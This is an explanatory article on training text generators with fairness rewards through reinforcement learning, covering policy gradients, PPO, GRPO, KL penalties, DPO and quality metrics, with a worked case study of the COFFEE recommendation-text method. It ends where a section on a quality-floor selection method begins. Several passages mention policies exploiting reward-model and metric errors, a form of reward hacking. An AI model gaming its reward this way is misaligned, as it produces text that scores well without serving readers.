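# Training text generators with fairness rewards: what reinforcement learning gains in fairness and costs in quality

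## Fairness rewards and how text generators are trained on them

A text generator is a language model that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It reproduces patterns from text that people wrote, and some of those patterns are unfair. For example, a model may pair nurses with women and engineers with men, or give one group of users fuller answers than another. To reduce this unfairness, developers can filter the training text, edit the output, or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring rule gives each finished response a number called the reward, and an update makes higher-scoring responses more likely.

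A fairness reward is a component of that number. It falls when a response is biased or when the model serves groups of people unequally. In a common form, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = q(x, y) − λ u(x, y)

where q scores quality, u scores unfairness, and the fairness weight λ sets how much unfairness counts against quality. The two terms compete, because the safest way to avoid a biased remark about someone is often to write little about them. How much quality a given gain in fairness costs depends on the update rule, on the text the model already tends to produce, and on what q actually measures.

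### Aims and criteria of fairness

Developers use fairness rewards for three aims. The first is equal service to the people who receive the text, which means that women and men who ask for the same thing should get answers of the same quality. The difference between two groups' average scores, called the quality gap, measures how far a model falls short of this aim. A developer can close the gap by improving the worse answers or by making the better ones worse, which is called levelling down. The second aim is unbiased content about the people the text describes, and a classifier or human judge checks each response for stereotypes or slurs. The third is chosen proportions across a whole body of output. For example, a developer may want half of all generated biographies to be about women.

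A model can meet one aim and miss the others. For example, it may write half of its biographies about women but describe those women by their looks. Some aims are also easier to turn into a reward than others. A classifier can score a single response for stereotypes, but a quality gap or a proportion exists only across many responses, so the developer has to find a way to translate a shortfall in the whole set into rewards for individual texts.

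Formal fairness criteria come from work on classifiers, such as models that approve or refuse loans. Let S be the protected attribute, Ŷ the model's decision and Y the correct decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b) for any two groups a and b.
- Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same correct decision: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1. True positive rates and false positive rates then match across groups.
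- Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different.

If the groups differ in how often approval is correct, a model whose decisions carry any information about Y cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, so a developer has to choose between them.

For a text generator, the text's quality score, its sentiment, or whether the model refused to answer takes the place of the loan decision. Equalized odds requires a correct answer to condition on, so it suits question answering better than advertising copy. Testers usually approximate counterfactual fairness with counterfactual pairs, which are two prompts that differ only in a detail such as a name or a pronoun.

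Papers use these terms differently. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies all three criteria to the probability that a reward model ranks the response people preferred above the one they rejected. Its version of counterfactual fairness requires this probability to be equal across protected groups that share an "unrestricted" attribute such as age or education, which is demographic parity within subgroups. Because this criterion doesn't compare inputs that differ only in the protected attribute, a model could satisfy it on average and still treat many such pairs differently.

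### From a reward to an update

In supervised training, a developer computes how improbable a target text is under the model and differentiates that quantity with respect to the model's parameters. A reward cannot be differentiated this directly because it depends on text the model samples as discrete tokens. A tiny change in a parameter either leaves a sampled word the same or replaces it with another, so there is no gradual change to differentiate. Human ratings and most automatic quality scores add a further difficulty because they give a single number for a finished text, with no derivative with respect to the words.

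Policy gradient methods get around the obstacle by differentiating the probability of the text. Reinforcement learning treats the generator as a policy π(y | x), a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The average reward for a prompt is

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y)

summed over all possible responses y. Only π depends on the parameters. Since the gradient of any positive function equals the function times the gradient of its logarithm, ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

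∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

The last expression is an average over the model's own responses, which a developer can estimate by sampling a few. The reward appears in it only as a number. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the model already computes. The REINFORCE algorithm samples responses, scores them and takes a step along this estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the full derivation for sequences of tokens and builds the later algorithms on it.

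REINFORCE in this bare form is noisy. If every response to a prompt scores between 7 and 8, every sampled response becomes more likely, including the poor ones, and training favors the good ones only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline b, such as the average reward, reduces this noise. The difference R − b is called the advantage. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged because E[ b ∇log π ] = b Σ ∇π, and the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero.

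### PPO and GRPO

Sampling text is slow, and developers like to take several update steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and under the policy that sampled it, and it limits how far the ratio can profitably move. For an advantage A, the method maximises

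min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip holds ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.10 gains nothing more from the batch once its probability passes 0.12. For its baseline, PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. That network is often about as large as the generator itself.

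*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which described a language model for mathematics, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It keeps PPO's clipped ratio and drops the value model. For each prompt it samples n responses with rewards r₁, …, rₙ, and it gives every token of response i the advantage

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ) ) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

The "group" in the name refers to this set of responses, not to a group of people. The DeepSeekMath training run used 64 responses per question.

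Because the formula subtracts the mean, it cancels any penalty that is the same for all n responses. A developer who computes a quality gap between men and women over a whole batch and deducts it equally from every reward will therefore not change the update. The penalty has to differ between responses to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the fairness weight λ when the responses differ only in the penalty. Suppose that four responses are equally good and one of them is biased, so that the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −λ. The biased response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get 0.58, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. The weight therefore matters only for prompts where quality varies too. Lambert notes more generally that the division magnifies small differences in reward, and describes a variant of GRPO that omits it.

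### Reward models and the KL penalty

The quality term q often comes from a reward model r, a network trained on human comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt x and choose the one they prefer, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The probability of this choice is usually assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives it as σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained model only approximates human judgment, and it may score text unfairly for some groups.

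Reinforcement learning finds the imperfections, since a response that the reward model overrates gets a high reward like any other. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the reference model π₀, the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on text that the reference model finds unlikely. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, and GRPO puts it into the loss directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves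 variety.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because maximizing average reward alone gives no credit for variety.

In 2022, researchers still disputed whether reinforcement learning suited language at all. That year, in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters, to continue film reviews as positively as possible, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Before training, the average sentiment score was 0.489 and the perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text is according to a language model, was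 32.2. PPO with a KL penalty raised sentiment to 0.602 and perplexity to 33.8. Without the penalty, sentiment rose much further, to 0.838, but the text became less fluent, with a perplexity of 41.9.

In the same study, changing the discount factor, which sets how much of the final reward goes to early tokens, raised perplexity to 41.0 even with the KL penalty in place. The training set-up, as well as the reward, can therefore reduce fluency. On tasks where the reference model was poor to begin with, the penalty led the trained model to repeat parts of its input. Starting from a model that had already had supervised training on the task reduced this problem.

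The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Collecting both terms under one average gives −β E[ log( π / (π₀ exp(r/β)) ) ], which is, up to a constant, −β times the divergence between π and the distribution

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide, so π* is the optimum. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward. A bias penalty of size λ cuts the odds of a biased response, relative to an equally good unbiased one, by a factor of exp(λ/β). What matters is the size of the fairness weight relative to β, and a value of λ reported without β means little. A response that the reference model would never produce stays at zero whatever its reward.

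Training only approaches this optimum, and the penalty guarantees less variety than is often assumed. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that with a small β the optimum itself tends to concentrate on few responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a further collapse when the network cannot represent the optimum, because training then drifts towards narrow distributions that it can represent. A large β has drawbacks too. In a study of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the penalty preserved diversity but lowered accuracy in training. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models now omit the penalty. They mostly train on problems with checkable answers, where there is no reward model to exploit. A bias classifier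 is much more like a reward model than an answer key, so their practice may not carry over to fairness rewards.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt. Response A is detailed and biased, B is detailed and unbiased, and C is bland and unbiased. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and their quality scores are 1, 1 and 0.4. The formula for the optimum gives the following results.

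| Reward | A (detailed, biased) | B (detailed, unbiased) | C (bland, unbiased) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Bias penalty of 2β | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Bias penalty of 2β, plus 2β × quality | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Bias penalty of 4β, plus 4β × quality | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

The bias penalty alone cuts the share of biased text from 0.60 to 0.17 and lowers average quality from 0.82 to 0.63. No term in the reward favors bland text, but B and C receive the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of one to three, and C gains three quarters of the probability that A loses. As the penalty grows, A's share approaches zero and average quality falls toward 0.55.

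Adding a reward of 2β times quality brings quality back to 0.80, but bias also returns to 0.30. The quality term favours A and B equally, and for A it cancels the bias penalty. From these figures, it seems that a developer must choose between fairness and quality.

The last row shows that the choice depends partly on β. Doubling both rewards, which is equivalent to halving β, gives less bias and better text than the reference model, because the policy can now move far enough to make B its usual response. With no KL penalty, the policy would always produce B. Dropping the penalty is riskier in practice than this example suggests, because the example assumes quality scores without error, and a real reward model has errors that the policy can exploit.

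The loss in quality also depends on the reference model's probabilities. If B had a reference probability of 0.3 and C one of 0.1, the same bias penalty of 2β would lower average quality only from 0.94 to 0.88. Quality falls little when the model already tends to give good unbiased answers, but if its unbiased answers are mostly evasive, a penalty on bias makes it more evasive.

### Direct Preference Optimization

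Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without sampling responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward and obtain r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The awkward quantity Z(x), a sum over every possible text, is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss that involves only the policy and the reference model:

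L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

Training needs a fixed set of response pairs, each with a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻, but no separate reward model. The update raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The standard DPO loss has no λ to increase, so a developer who wants fairness has to put it into the pairs by marking the less biased response as the better one. The balance between fairness and quality then depends on which pairs the dataset contains and on how the labeller ranked a dull, fair response against a vivid, biased one. Another weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. Lambert describes how training often lowers the probability of both, and lowers that of the worse one more. The lost probability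 goes to text outside the dataset, which no one has judged for fairness.

### Measures of quality

Whether a fairness reward appears to reduce text quality depends heavily on the metric used. Each common metric can miss a real loss or show one that didn't occur.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under some language model. A perplexity of 32 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Perplexity detects garbled text well, but it doesn't measure whether text is true, relevant or informative. Stock phrases score very well, so a drift from detailed to bland responses can look like an improvement. Perplexity can also rise without any loss to the reader, because a scoring model that has learned a stereotype assigns lower probability to sentences that break it.

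BLEU and ROUGE compare the output with a human-written reference text. BLEU measures what share of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. ROUGE mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Both give good paraphrases low scores and barely lower the score for a wrong name or a missing "not". If the reference texts are biased, a fairer output matches them less and scores worse. BERTScore compares words by their vector representations in a language model, so "doctor" and "physician" count as near matches. It handles paraphrase better, but two sentences that differ in one decisive fact may still score as almost the same.

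A reward model can score any response without a reference text. Its score is weak evidence of quality when the same model supplied the training reward, because a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model's errors will score highest. A separate reward model is a better check if it does not share those errors.

Human ratings come closest to what the other measures are meant to estimate, and they can contradict those measures. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that adding PPO to supervised training improved automatic metric scores on every task, but human raters preferred the purely supervised model on two of the five tasks they judged, which suggests that PPO had exploited the metrics there. Raters also disagree with one another. When the same researchers asked raters to compare pairs of sentences for common sense and fluency, agreement reached only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance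 and 1 is unanimity. Korbak and colleagues cite two influential projects in which annotators agreed on 68 and 72 percent of comparisons, and they warn that crowdworkers, often from the United States alone, may not represent the wider public. If few raters belong to the group that a fairness reward is meant to help, their ratings may miss what matters to that group.

Averaging any of these scores over all users can also hide large losses in quality for some of them. If a group makes up a tenth of the users and the quality of its text falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while everyone else's stays at 0.8, the overall average falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. A study has to report quality separately for each group to show whether a small average drop was small for every group.

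## Equal detail in product recommendations for men and women

Online shops often add a sentence or two to a recommendation to explain why a product might suit the customer. A language model trained on customer reviews can write these explanations for each customer. In *COFFEE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that such a model gave men more detail than women, and they used a fairness reward to narrow the gap. They presented the work at a language processing conference in December 2023 and describe it as the first study of whether personalised text is equally good for different groups of users. They measure quality with a simple count, so the reward can be followed from single texts to the final results.

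### Where the gap comes from

Feature coverage is the number of different product features that a text mentions. A text about a game's graphics, sound and price has a coverage of three. In Amazon reviews of films and television series, men mention more features on average than women. Wang and colleagues trained PETER, a small transformer model that writes a text from a user ID and a product ID. The model reproduced this pattern. Its texts about films and television mentioned 5.61 features on average, and texts for men mentioned 0.57 more than texts for women. For video games, the average was 6.53 and the gap was 1.18.

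Two customers in the games data illustrate the gap. Chadwick had reviewed a Wii controller, commenting on its design, comfort and price, while Noemi had reviewed the same controller in five words. PETER wrote three sentences for Chadwick, but for Noemi it wrote only that "the controller worked very well".

The researchers also applied their method to reviewed items instead of users. On Yelp, a review site, customers write more about expensive restaurants. PETER's texts mentioned 3.26 features for the cheapest restaurants and 4.03 for the most expensive, which puts cheaper restaurants at a disadvantage even when their food and service are just as good. The reviews themselves ranged more widely, from 3.15 to 4.38, so here the model weakened the pattern in its training data.

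The gap would simply be good personalisation if women who write short reviews also prefer to read short texts. Wang and colleagues accept that personalised text should reflect a user's tastes and style, but they treat detail as a matter of quality. They asked crowdworkers to rate texts for informativeness, detail and helpfulness, and compared the ratings with several automatic measures, including feature coverage, length, grammar and redundancy. Only feature coverage was consistently related to the ratings, among both female and male raters. This is reasonable evidence that women value detail too, although the raters were paid workers judging texts written for strangers.

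### A counterfactual version of each user

A tester can build a counterfactual pair for a chatbot by changing a name in the prompt. PETER, however, receives only a user ID, which it converts into an embedding, a list of numbers learned from that user's reviews. Those numbers mix information about the user's gender with information about their tastes.

COFFEE therefore gives each user one embedding for gender, shared by all users of the same gender, and another for individual preferences. The gender embedding enters the model as a separate attribute token, so the researchers can create a counterfactual user by replacing "male" with "female" and keeping the preferences the same.

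This works only if the preference embedding contains no information about gender. To remove such information, COFFEE adds a discriminator, a second network trained to predict the user's gender from the embedding. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's predictions and updating the generator so that its embeddings make gender harder to predict.

The fairness requirement is that the real and the counterfactual user should receive equally detailed texts on average. Let Q be the number of features in a text, a the user's recorded gender and a′ the other gender. The complete loss, which training tries to lower, is

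L = L_gen + λ_D log D(v, a) + λ | E[Q | a] − E[Q | a′] |

Here v is the preference embedding and D(v, a) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct gender. The weight λ_D sets the strength of this adversarial term. The last term is the gap penalty, and λ is the fairness weight.

L_gen is an ordinary supervised loss that falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the user's actual review. It serves much the same purpose as a quality reward and a KL penalty in other methods, because it keeps the model close to text that people wrote. It also directly opposes the gap penalty, because the women's reviews it trains the model to imitate mention fewer features than the men's.

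Wang and colleagues first train the model without the gap penalty. They then freeze the embeddings and fine-tune the model with the penalty for one pass through the training data. The first-stage model, which has the attribute token but no fairness reward, is an important comparison for the results below.

The counterfactual is weaker for films and television because λ_D was 0 for films, compared with 0.5 for games and restaurants, so the discriminator had no effect on the film model. That model's preference embeddings may still contain information about gender, so switching the token may change only part of gender's influence.

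### From the gap to rewards for single texts

The gap penalty depends on sampled text, so the researchers train with a policy gradient, which needs a reward for each text. Q can therefore also be a human rating or an outside tool's score.

For each user and product, the method samples N texts for the real user and N for the counterfactual user. It counts the features in each text and computes Δ, the real user's average minus the counterfactual user's. If Δ is positive, the gap shrinks when detailed texts become less likely for the real user or more likely for the counterfactual user. Each text gets a reward in proportion to its own feature count:

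real user: r(y) = −sign(Δ) Q(y) / N

counterfactual user: r(y) = +sign(Δ) Q(y) / N

where sign(Δ) is 1 when Δ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The formula divides responsibility for the gap among the texts, and the rewards differ enough from text to text to survive the subtraction of a baseline.

A model can earn these rewards equally by raising the lower average or reducing the higher one, so it could close the gap by writing the same bland sentence for everyone. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues introduce a promotion weight η between 0 and 1. They multiply the rewards for the version of the user with the lower average by η, and those for the other version by 1 − η. A value above 0.5 gives more weight to improving the poorer texts.

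The method then centres the rewards by subtracting, from each one, the average reward for the same version of the user. The result is the text's advantage A(y). The update moves the generator's parameters along

Σ A(y) ∇log π(y)

summed over all 2N texts. The published formula sets this sum equal to the gradient of the gap penalty, but a minus sign is missing. The rewards already have the opposite sign to the penalty, so the sum points in the direction in which the penalty falls, as the researchers evidently intended.

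### One update in numbers

Suppose the real user is a man, and the method samples two texts for him and two for his female counterpart. His texts mention 8 and 6 features, and hers mention 5 and 3. The averages are 7 and 4, so Δ is 3, which is positive. With η = 0.6, the man's rewards have a weight of 0.4 and the woman's a weight of 0.6.

| Text | Features | Weighted reward | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
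| Real user (man), first text | 8 | −8/2 × 0.4 = −1.6 | −0.2 |
| Real user (man), second text | 6 | −6/2 × 0.4 = −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Counterfactual user (woman), first text | 5 | 5/2 × 0.6 = 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Counterfactual user (woman), second text | 3 | 3/2 × 0.6 = 0.9 | −0.3 |

The update makes the woman's five-feature text more likely and her three-feature text less likely, so her recommendations become more detailed. The man's become less detailed because the update makes his six-feature text more likely and his eight-feature text less likely.

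The promotion weight η controls the balance between these two effects. At η = 0.5, all four centred rewards have a size of 0.25, so the push to shorten the man's list of features is as strong as the push to lengthen the woman's. At η = 1, the man's rewards are zero and the woman's are +0.5 and −0.5. The researchers chose η for each dataset, using 0.6 for games and films and 0.5 for restaurants. Both values are below 1, so the reward in every main experiment discouraged detail in the more detailed texts as well as encouraging it in the less detailed ones.

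The example also shows that the size of the gap does not affect the size of the rewards. If the woman's texts had mentioned 7 and 5 features, the gap would have been 1 instead of 3, but the centred rewards would have been the same. The pressure stays constant until Δ changes sign. With only a few samples, Δ can have the wrong sign by chance, and the update then widens the true gap. If both texts for one version of the user mention the same number of features, their centred rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

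The method also works pair by pair. When the female version gets more detail for a given user and product, the method reduces that detail. It equalises treatment for each user without specifically favouring women as a group.

### Levelling down

Reducing the detail given to the man is an example of levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object to levelling down when the loss to the better-served group doesn't help anyone else. One of their examples is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. The closure treated Black and white residents equally but left Black residents without a public pool, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1971.

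They accept that taking something from an advantaged group can be justified when a good is scarce, as with university places or sports funding. Detail in a recommendation text is not scarce. Giving a man a text that lists eight features takes nothing away from a woman, so the −0.2 and +0.2 in the example serve only to make two averages equal.

Methods that penalise a gap tend to level down because that is an easy way to reduce it. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain this for classifiers, where changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces a gap with the least loss of accuracy. A similar argument applies to text. Suppose the supervised loss rises by the square of the distance a group's average moves. Closing a gap of 3 by moving both averages 1.5 adds 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 to the loss, while moving only one average adds 3² = 9. Training therefore favours meeting in the middle unless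 something in the reward discourages it.

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, reached a similar conclusion for generative models in general. They define a model as fair if its output is equally far from real data for every group. When they reduced the gap between men and women in an image model from 2.2 to 0.3 percentage points, recall (how much of the variety in real images the model covers) fell from 91.7 to 86.6 percent for the best-served group. They considered a gap penalty of the same form as COFFEE's but judged it impractical for such distances. Training methods can usually estimate the distances well enough to reduce them or to increase them, but not both, and a penalty on the difference requires both. COFFEE avoids this difficulty because it can count the features in any text.

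Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard that every group must reach, as an alternative to equality. They tested it on census data with a classifier that gave men positive decisions more often than women. Requiring equal rates lowered the rate for men, while a rising minimum increased the rate for women until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. At the same level of equality, the rising minimum was usually less accurate. In COFFEE, a minimum of six features would give no reason to change the man's texts in the example and would reward more detail in the woman's until her average reached six.

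Mittelstadt and colleagues also point out that researchers often report only the gap between groups, which makes it impossible to see which group became worse off. This applies to COFFEE, where the results after training include the gap and the overall average but no separate averages for men and women.

### Results for games, films and restaurants

Wang and colleagues compared COFFEE with several simpler methods. One uses a discriminator to remove gender from the user embeddings. Another deletes reviews from the training data until men's and women's reviews are almost equally detailed. A third, back-translation, translates the reviews into Chinese and back into English to make their style more uniform. A fourth trains the model with the attribute token but ignores the token when generating text. They also tested a version of COFFEE that adds the number of tokens to the feature count in Q.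 The table gives the results for video games, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Gap in features | Average features | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PETER | 1.18 | 6.53 | 19.95 | 14.14 |
| Discriminator on user embeddings | 0.62 | 6.12 | 16.13 | 12.84 |
| Balanced training reviews | 1.13 | 4.28 | 18.20 | 13.91 |
| Back-translation | 0.65 | 5.42 | 13.42 | 9.55 |
| Attribute token, ignored when writing | 0.63 | 5.26 | 16.55 | 12.72 |
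| Attribute token, no fairness reward | 1.40 | 5.78 | 17.73 | 14.08 |
| COFFEE | 0.68 | 6.34 | 16.73 | 14.12 |
| COFFEE with token count | 0.08 | 6.27 | 17.38 | 14.02 |

The basic version of COFFEE reduced the gap from 1.18 to 0.68. Three simpler methods reduced it slightly further, but each lost more quality than COFFEE did, as measured by ROUGE-1, BERTScore and the average number of features. Adding the token count to COFFEE almost eliminated the gap.

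The token count probably helps for two reasons. Texts often have the same number of features but rarely the same length, so more of them receive a useful reward. The sum of the two counts is also much larger and more variable than the feature count alone, which has the same effect as raising λ. But length makes up most of the sum, so this version mainly trains the model to write equally long texts for men and women.

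The loss in quality from raw PETER to COFFEE seems to depend on the metric. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's actual review, fell by 3.22 points, while BERTScore fell by only 0.02. BERTScore can detect a loss of quality in these data, since back-translation lowered it to 9.55.

Most of the 3.22-point loss in ROUGE-1 occurred without the fairness reward. The model with only an attribute token had already lost 2.22 points, falling to 17.73. The reward accounts for the remaining 1.00, or 0.35 if Q includes the token count. Even this may overstate the harm, because a more detailed text for a woman who wrote a five-word review overlaps less with that review. Adding the reward to NRT, an older recurrent model, also lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.00, from 18.94 to 17.94, which supports the estimate.

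The results for films were better. COFFEE reduced the gap from 0.57 to 0.07, while ROUGE-1 fell from 18.04 to 17.77 and BERTScore rose from 19.93 to 20.13. Both scores were higher than those of the model that had no fairness reward. With the token count, the gap disappeared and ROUGE-1 rose to 19.34, but BLEU-4, which checks for matching sequences of four words, fell from 2.20 to 1.39. For restaurants, the average gap between price ranges fell from 0.51 to 0.13, while BERTScore rose from 19.82 to 20.58 and ROUGE-1 fell from 18.71 to 17.97. The attribute token had not reduced ROUGE-1 for restaurants, so the reward caused the whole loss.

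The attribute token alone had no consistent effect on fairness. It widened the gap for games and restaurants and narrowed it for films. Vérine and colleagues saw the same inconsistency when they fine-tuned four language models to write biographies and stated the subject's gender in the prompt. The difference in quality between men's and women's biographies narrowed for two models and widened for the other two.

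### Who gained and who lost

Let p be the share of texts written for men. The men's average is then the overall average plus (1 − p) times the gap, and the women's is the overall average minus p times the gap. Wang and colleagues do not report p, so the next table assumes that it is one half. It also assumes that the men's average remained higher after training.

| Model | Games, men | Games, women | Films, men | Films, women |
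|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PETER | 7.12 | 5.94 | 5.90 | 5.33 |
| Attribute token, no fairness reward | 6.48 | 5.08 | 5.50 | 5.13 |
| COFFEE | 6.68 | 6.00 | 5.49 | 5.42 |
| COFFEE with token count | 6.31 | 6.23 | 5.08 | 5.08 |

Compared with raw PETER, COFFEE gave men noticeably less detail and women barely more. For games, men got 0.44 fewer features on average and women got 0.06 more. The drop for men does not depend on the assumption about p, because the overall average and the gap between men and women both fell.

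The results are much better when compared with the model that had no fairness reward. Recommendations for women gained 0.92 features for games and 0.29 for films, while those for men gained 0.20 for games and lost almost none for films. It seems that the first stage of training reduced detail for everyone and that the fairness reward then restored it, mostly for women. A developer who could add the attribute token without this initial loss might close much of the gap by adding detail for women rather than removing it for men.

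The version with the token count is less encouraging. For films, it eliminated the gap between men and women, which is the best result in the study by the usual standard of reporting only the gap. But both groups received 5.08 features, fewer than either received from raw PETER. Women would have gained from this version only if men had made up more than 93 percent of the data.

### The fairness weight and the human ratings

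Wang and colleagues also varied λ on the film data to show the trade-off between fairness and quality. They measured fairness by the average absolute gap between a user and their counterfactual, which is what the penalty targets. As λ rose from 0 to 0.5, this gap fell by about 77 percent and BERTScore by about 3 percent.

The starting values cast doubt on these figures. The caption gives a gap of 12.42 and a BERTScore of 14.08 at λ = 0, but the main results for films give 1.47 and 19.72 for the same model. The BERTScore matches the games data, but the gap matches neither dataset. In the main results, where λ was 0.2, the gap for films fell by only 23 percent and BERTScore rose. The experiment suggests that the penalty can narrow the gap considerably before BERTScore falls, but it doesn't reliably show how much a given reduction lowers quality.

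The absolute gap would also be above zero for a perfectly fair model, because the researchers estimate each average from three texts, and two sets of three random texts rarely have the same average. If feature counts have a standard deviation of 2, a model that treats both versions of a user identically would show an average gap of about 1.3. COFFEE's remaining gaps of 1.26 for games and 1.13 for films could therefore be mostly noise. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, reports that newer models also explain decisions at different length when only the person's name or group changes. The test has a similar weakness, however, because it only checks whether absolute differences are greater than zero.

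Crowdworkers saw a film title with two texts, one for a real user and one for the same user with the gender switched, and rated each text from 1 to 5. These ratings do not depend on feature counts. Wang and colleagues collected 150 valid questionnaires for raw PETER and 150 for COFFEE.

| Rating | Gap, raw PETER | Gap, COFFEE | Average, raw PETER | Average, COFFEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.85 | 0.57 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
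| Detail | 0.82 | 0.64 | 2.52 | 2.38 |
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.58 | 2.59 | 2.56 |

The gaps narrowed by 21 to 35 percent, and all three reductions were statistically significant. Informativeness and helpfulness stayed about the same on average. Detail, the property the reward was meant to equalise, fell by 0.14, the largest change in average quality. The researchers call the two models comparable in quality. Without separate averages for men and women, readers cannot tell whose texts lost detail.

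Raw PETER has no attribute token to switch, so Wang and colleagues leave its counterfactual gaps blank in the automatic results. However, they do not explain how they produced its counterfactual texts for the human raters.

### Limits of the measures

The Amazon data do not record gender, so Wang and colleagues used a software tool to guess it from users' names and excluded everyone whose name the tool could not confidently classify as male or female. The results leave out people with ambiguous names or names unknown to the tool, and treat gender as binary. Wrong guesses also make a gap between men and women look smaller. If the tool misclassified a tenth of each group and the groups were equally large, a true gap of 1 would appear as 0.8.

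Feature coverage does not measure whether a statement is true or relevant, so rewarding it does not train the model to write true or useful statements. PETER's text for Chadwick was about a Wii controller, but most of it praised the Wii U, a different console, and its gamepad. After training with COFFEE, Noemi's text grew to three sentences and included "i love the feel of the box". It scored better, but a shopper would have learned little about the controller from it. The human evaluation did not test whether the texts were true or useful either, since the raters judged how informative a text seemed and had no way to check it.

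The gap penalty also compares only averages. If one version of a user always gets texts with four features, and the other gets texts with eight features half the time and none the other half, the penalty is zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work could also match the spread of quality.

The counterfactual gap measures only part of the difference between men and women. For games, the model with no fairness reward had a gap of 1.40 between the two groups, but switching the gender of everyone in a group changed that group's average by only 0.75. The rest may come from traces of gender in the preference embeddings or from differences in the games that men and women review. With COFFEE, switching gender changed the average by 0.32, and a gap of 0.68 between the groups remained.

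### Selecting texts above a quality floor

A developer can also pursue equal treatment in personalised text without a policy gradient. In *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, Islam (2026) studied messages that try to persuade readers to support climate policy or vaccination. The prompt states the reader's gender, age group and region, and the generator tends to vary its tone with these details. Islam measured the differences by comparing pairs of messages whose prompts differed only in gender or age group.

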